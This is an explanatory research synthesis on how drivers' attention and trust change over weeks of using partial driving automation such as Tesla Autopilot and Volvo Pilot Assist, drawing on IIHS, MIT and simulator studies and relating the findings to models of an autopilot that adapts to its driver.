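Most evidence on how drivers' habits change concerns partial automation, which controls a car's speed and steering while the driver supervises and remains responsible. Few studies follow the same drivers beyond a single session. The two most useful here are month-long field studies that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit, ran with the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In both, volunteers used a borrowed car fitted with cameras as if it were their own.

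### How fast habits change, and whether they settle

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for four weeks. Tesla's Autopilot required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and sent a reminder when it detected no steering force. The first reminder was silent, with a small icon and a flashing blue light. If the driver didn't respond, the car added sounds, and eventually it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

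The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 alerts. Mueller and colleagues estimated these weekly rates:

| Week | Silent reminders only, per 1,000 miles | Escalated alerts, per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 |

The drivers were learning how the reminders worked. Their lapses in attention became more frequent but shorter, and they responded before the alerts became unpleasant. In the seconds around a silent reminder, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1.

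Some of these habits seem to have settled quickly. The rate of silent reminders hardly rose after week 3. Their average length fell by about half a second in week 2 and then stayed roughly the same. But Mueller and colleagues don't know whether behaviour had stabilised by week 4, and escalated alerts were still becoming rarer.

In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 45 people make a simulated city commute five times, a day or two apart. Trust in the automation rose in small steps. It was clearly higher before the fourth drive than before the first, and rose more slowly after that. Nkusi and colleagues also describe an earlier road test of a simpler assistance system, in which 15 people made ten drives each. Their trust levelled off at about the fifth drive and followed the power law of learning.

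Under that law, the adaptation remaining after t trips is proportional to t^(−b) for some positive b. If b is 0.5 and the amount remaining after the first trip is 1, the second trip reduces it by 0.29, but the 101st reduces it by only 0.0005. Because the driver's total change is limited, this pattern suits an autopilot that responds to the previous trip, even though the policy change magnitude ρ₂ stays large.

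Drivers' behaviour may not follow their trust, though. In the simulator, people looked away from the road about 20% of the time on each of the five drives. The monitoring system probably kept this figure steady, because it warned anyone who looked away for more than 5 seconds at once or for a total of 10 seconds in any 30-second period.

### A rough figure for the change per trip

The other field study, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), observed 29 people who each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system combines adaptive cruise control with automatic lane centring. Analysts watched video of the drivers and marked when they were doing something else with their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, adjusting the central screen, eating or grooming. They counted only driving above 25 miles per hour on motorways and similar roads.

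Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project, so Reagan and colleagues divided the drivers into three groups, one for each version. The table gives the percentage of driving time that each group spent distracted:

| | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (before the updates) | 12.1 | 16.8 | 5.7 | 18.8 |
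| Group B (after the first) | 12.8 | 9.6 | 7.4 | 24.7 |
| Group C (after both) | 15.2 | 18.7 | 31.8 | 33.7 |

Group B's increase with Pilot Assist was statistically significant. Group A's was not, though it was also large.

The changes per trip given here are rough estimates made from these figures, not results from the published study. In group B, the probability of distraction rose by 0.173 and the probability of attention fell by the same amount, for a total change of 0.346. The median driver made 11 trips on these roads in the first fortnight and five in the second, so the middles of the two periods are about eight trips apart. If the change was steady, it was about 0.043 per trip. The same calculation gives 0.023 for group A and 0.002 for group C.

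If ρ₂ were 0.043 and the mixing time were 10, the simple method of responding to the previous trip would have a loss bound of about 0.99 per step when the driver has full influence. That guarantees almost nothing, because the loss can never exceed 1 per step. With no influence, the bound would be 0.09. A distracted driver probably falls in between, because distraction affects the car's path only when the driver should have intervened.

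The true ρ₂ could be much larger than 0.043, because ρ₂ is a maximum and 0.043 is an average over situations, trips and people. If the whole change had happened all at once, ρ₂ would be at least about 0.35. The estimate also includes trips on which the driver never turned on Pilot Assist, so the change per trip with the system in use was probably greater.

The estimate is also based on very little driving. Group B's ten drivers together used Pilot Assist for 2.4 hours of the analysed driving in the first fortnight and 0.6 hours in the second. They were therefore distracted for about 11 minutes in the first period and 9 in the second. With so few minutes, a few long meals eaten while driving could account for much of the rise in the share of time they were distracted.

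A month of data isn't enough to test the slow-change condition, which requires changes to be smaller when there are more trips, because any value of ρ₂ measured over 20 trips fits the condition with a suitable constant. Testing it would require following drivers for much longer and checking whether their changes kept shrinking.

Group C's drivers come closest to following a stationary policy. In the first two weeks, they were distracted about twice as much with Pilot Assist as without it, but a fixed policy can produce this difference if the state includes whether the system is on.

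### Drift or sudden jumps

Averages like these can make sudden changes look gradual. Suppose ten drivers each go from being distracted 5% of the time to 30%, one driver on the first trip, another on the second, and so on. Each driver's policy changes by 0.5 all at once, but the group's average changes by only 0.05 per trip over ten trips. The Volvo figures combine whole fortnights and the Tesla figures combine whole weeks, so both are consistent with drivers who change suddenly.

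A software update might cause such a jump. The first Volvo update kept automatic steering active in more places, such as past exits without lane lines. The second made the warnings to hold the wheel more noticeable. Group C, which had both updates, was highly distracted from the start, while groups A and B reached that level only later.

However, group C also received different training, which emphasised the benefits of the automation, while the other groups heard more about its limits. Its members also drove more than twice as many hours on the analysed roads. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, Reagan says that the researchers couldn't be sure the differences came from the software. Because each group drove with one version throughout, the comparison doesn't show how someone reacts when a familiar car changes.

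Tesla sent out many software updates during the study by Mueller and colleagues, who did not examine the updates' effects. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* calls for longer studies, partly because changes in drivers and in software could combine in unforeseen ways.

An unpleasant surprise could also change a driver's habits at once, but being locked out of Autopilot did not always do so. Four of the 14 Tesla drivers had 16 lockouts between them, 12 of which involved one person. Three drivers tried to turn Autopilot back on after a lockout, in some cases within two seconds. Weekly lockouts fell from nine to four, two and then one over the four weeks. That decline looks more like gradual learning than a single lesson, but it mostly reflects one driver's behavior.

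Nkusi and colleagues staged a more serious event at the end of the fifth drive. The simulated car approached a construction barrier without slowing or giving a warning, while the automation still appeared active. Average trust had risen during earlier drives but fell after this one. The experiment ended there, so it's unknown whether the fall would have lasted.

Discovering a workaround is perhaps the most likely cause of a jump in a driver's behaviour, because the driver can use it on every later trip. Autopilot's sensor measured the turning force on the wheel, and in 126 of the alerts drivers stopped the reminder with a knee or another part of the body. Others turned a scroll wheel on the steering wheel, which the system also accepted as a sign of attention. Reagan and colleagues mention interviews in which Tesla owners described defeating the sensors to avoid alerts altogether. None of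 these studies reports how drivers' behaviour changed once they found a workaround.

### The last few seconds and the last few weeks

A driver's decision to take over depends partly on what the car has just done. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. Each recording covers the ten seconds before the assistance disengaged and the ten seconds after.

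Wang and Zhou looked in particular at cars closing in on the vehicle ahead. They used data on how people braked after taking over to model how a human would have handled the approach. The model is based on looming, which is the closing speed relative to the remaining distance. They then applied the model to the period when the assistance was still driving. If looming exceeded what the model predicted for a human driver, the assistance was more likely to disengage soon afterwards.

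This fits a driver who reacts to the last few seconds, and a designer could include those seconds in the state. But 20-second recordings can't show the effect of something that happened a week earlier. With an average of about seven drives per person, the collection also isn't well suited to tracking how individual habits develop.

The recordings also show that an override takes time. In about two-thirds of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began before the assistance disengaged, so both were briefly acting at the same time. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the assistance disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the time left before impact fell lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five. A model with short time steps would need to spread an override over several of them.

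Reminders also have a short-lived effect on where drivers look. In the Tesla study, drivers looked at the road 77% of the time in the ten seconds before a silent reminder, 56% during it, when many looked at the display instead, and 74% in the ten seconds after. They remembered what they learned about the timing of the alerts for much longer. By week 4, those who took their hands off the wheel again after an alert did so about a second sooner than in week 1. The driver's state therefore needs to include both the time since the last alert and how well the driver knows the system. A memory of one or two trips would miss how well the driver knows the system.

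The simulator provides some evidence that experience on earlier drives matters. For 23 of the 45 participants, the automation reached its limits five times per drive, each time asking the driver to take over four seconds before it switched off. The other 22 never met such a limit. When the car failed to slow for the barrier, the drivers who had met limits reacted faster:

| | No earlier limits | Five limits per drive |
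|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
| Intervened only after passing the 10 km/h sign | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

Nkusi and colleagues conclude that adaptation is "highly event-driven", meaning it depends more on what happens to drivers than on how long they use the system. That would favour models in which the driver remembers particular events over models that only count trips.

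The evidence for this conclusion is limited, because the two groups took part in separate studies several months apart. The group that encountered limits reported lower trust even before its first drive on the test route. Because the limits occurred on every drive, the experiment also can't separate the effect of the latest limits from that of the whole history.

Trust also fell slightly between drives, especially early on, and recovered during the next drive. A memory that fades over a few days would produce this pattern, but the changes were small.

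### What drivers want from the trip

The theory of a shared reward fits these drivers poorly. In the Tesla study, drivers spent 35% of the time around alerts on activities unrelated to driving, such as handling a phone, eating or talking to passengers. Mueller and colleagues report that regular users of partial automation find reminders only mildly annoying but strongly dislike measures such as lockouts. Over the month, drivers received more reminders and fewer escalations, as one would expect if they wanted their hands free and would tolerate a flashing light to keep them free.

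In effect, Autopilot had committed to a schedule of alerts, and the drivers adjusted to it much as a follower does in a Stackelberg problem. The data don't show that they found the best response, and habit could also explain their behaviour. But a designer who tested a new alert schedule against recordings of these drivers would miss how they adjust to it, because the recordings show only how they behaved under the old schedule.

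A driver who eats at the wheel may care less about safety than the designer does, or may care just as much but think the car can manage alone. Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that drivers consider such activities safer with the system on. In an IIHS survey of about 600 regular users of systems from Cadillac, Nissan/Infiniti and Tesla, many overestimated what their car could do, as the title *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* indicates. Researchers can't tell from video whether a driver has mistaken beliefs or different aims. Either can make it NP-hard to find the best policy to commit to, but better information can correct only mistaken beliefs.

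The forms of distraction also varied. In group B, time spent on eating, grooming and similar tasks with Pilot Assist rose from 1.1% to 24%, while use of phones and built-in screens fell from 6.7% to 1.3%. Group C mostly used phones and screens. Reagan and colleagues suggest that news of a coming ban on handheld phones in Massachusetts, where the study took place, may have affected groups B and C. Drivers' habits can change for reasons unrelated to the autopilot.

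How a system shares control may also influence what drivers are willing to do. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 owners. Owners whose cars let them steer without switching the automation off were 40–48% less likely than the others to say they would drive hands-free in unnerving conditions. However, the owners had chosen their own cars, and they may not do what they said they would.

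Adaptation can improve driving as well as worsen it. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* reports 103 interviews with people who had both Autopilot and a test version of Tesla's more ambitious system, FSD Beta. Some described hands-free driving, fatigue and fading skills, but some also said they drove less aggressively with Autopilot and had become better at taking over with FSD Beta. The interviewees found Autopilot relaxing and FSD Beta stressful, so what a driver learns from one system may not carry over to another.

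### From glances to a policy

The field studies mostly report averages, which can hide large differences between drivers' policies. Suppose one driver spends equal time in heavy and light traffic, and is distracted 5% of the time in heavy traffic and 35% in light traffic. Another is distracted 20% of the time everywhere. Both average 20%, but the second is much more likely to be looking away when the car needs help in heavy traffic. If the first driver starts commuting only in light traffic, their average rises to 35% without any change in policy. This could explain some of the changes in the Volvo study.

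Measures of attention can also disagree. McDonnell, Crabtree and colleagues (2024), in *This is your brain on autopilot 2.0*, tested 30 people in five cars before and after six weeks of everyday use. According to Reagan and colleagues, the drivers' mental workload with automation fell only on the simpler of two motorways, and after the six weeks it was still higher than in manual driving. One study found more distraction and another found a higher workload, possibly because their drivers, roads or measures differed.

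The samples are small, so the size of the changes is very uncertain. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, in a corrected account of an earlier analysis, reports that ten Volvo drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month with Pilot Assist as at the beginning. Reagan and colleagues later reanalysed this group and estimated that the odds had risen 9.6-fold between the first and second fortnights (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 33). The share of driving time with both hands off the wheel rose from 0.5% to 6.2%.

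The participants don't represent drivers in general either. Twelve of the 14 Tesla drivers and 38 of the 45 people in the simulator were men, and the average age in the simulator was under 30. All the Volvo drivers had attended college. They knew cameras were recording them, which may have made them more careful than they would be in their own cars.

The systems have also changed. The Volvo recordings date from 2016 to 2019, and the Tesla study used software from 2021 and 2022, when Autopilot did not yet monitor drivers through the cabin camera. Newer systems increasingly track the driver's gaze and allow hands-free driving, as the one in the 2026 simulator study did. Drivers may therefore replace workarounds that depend on turning the wheel with new ones.

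The car's sensors capture less about the driver than the researchers could observe. In 52% of the silent reminders where analysts could see the driver's hands, at least one hand was already touching the wheel, but Autopilot had registered no turning force and treated the driver as inattentive. An autopilot that learned from its own sensors would therefore have started with a wrong record of what the driver did, before trying to infer a policy.
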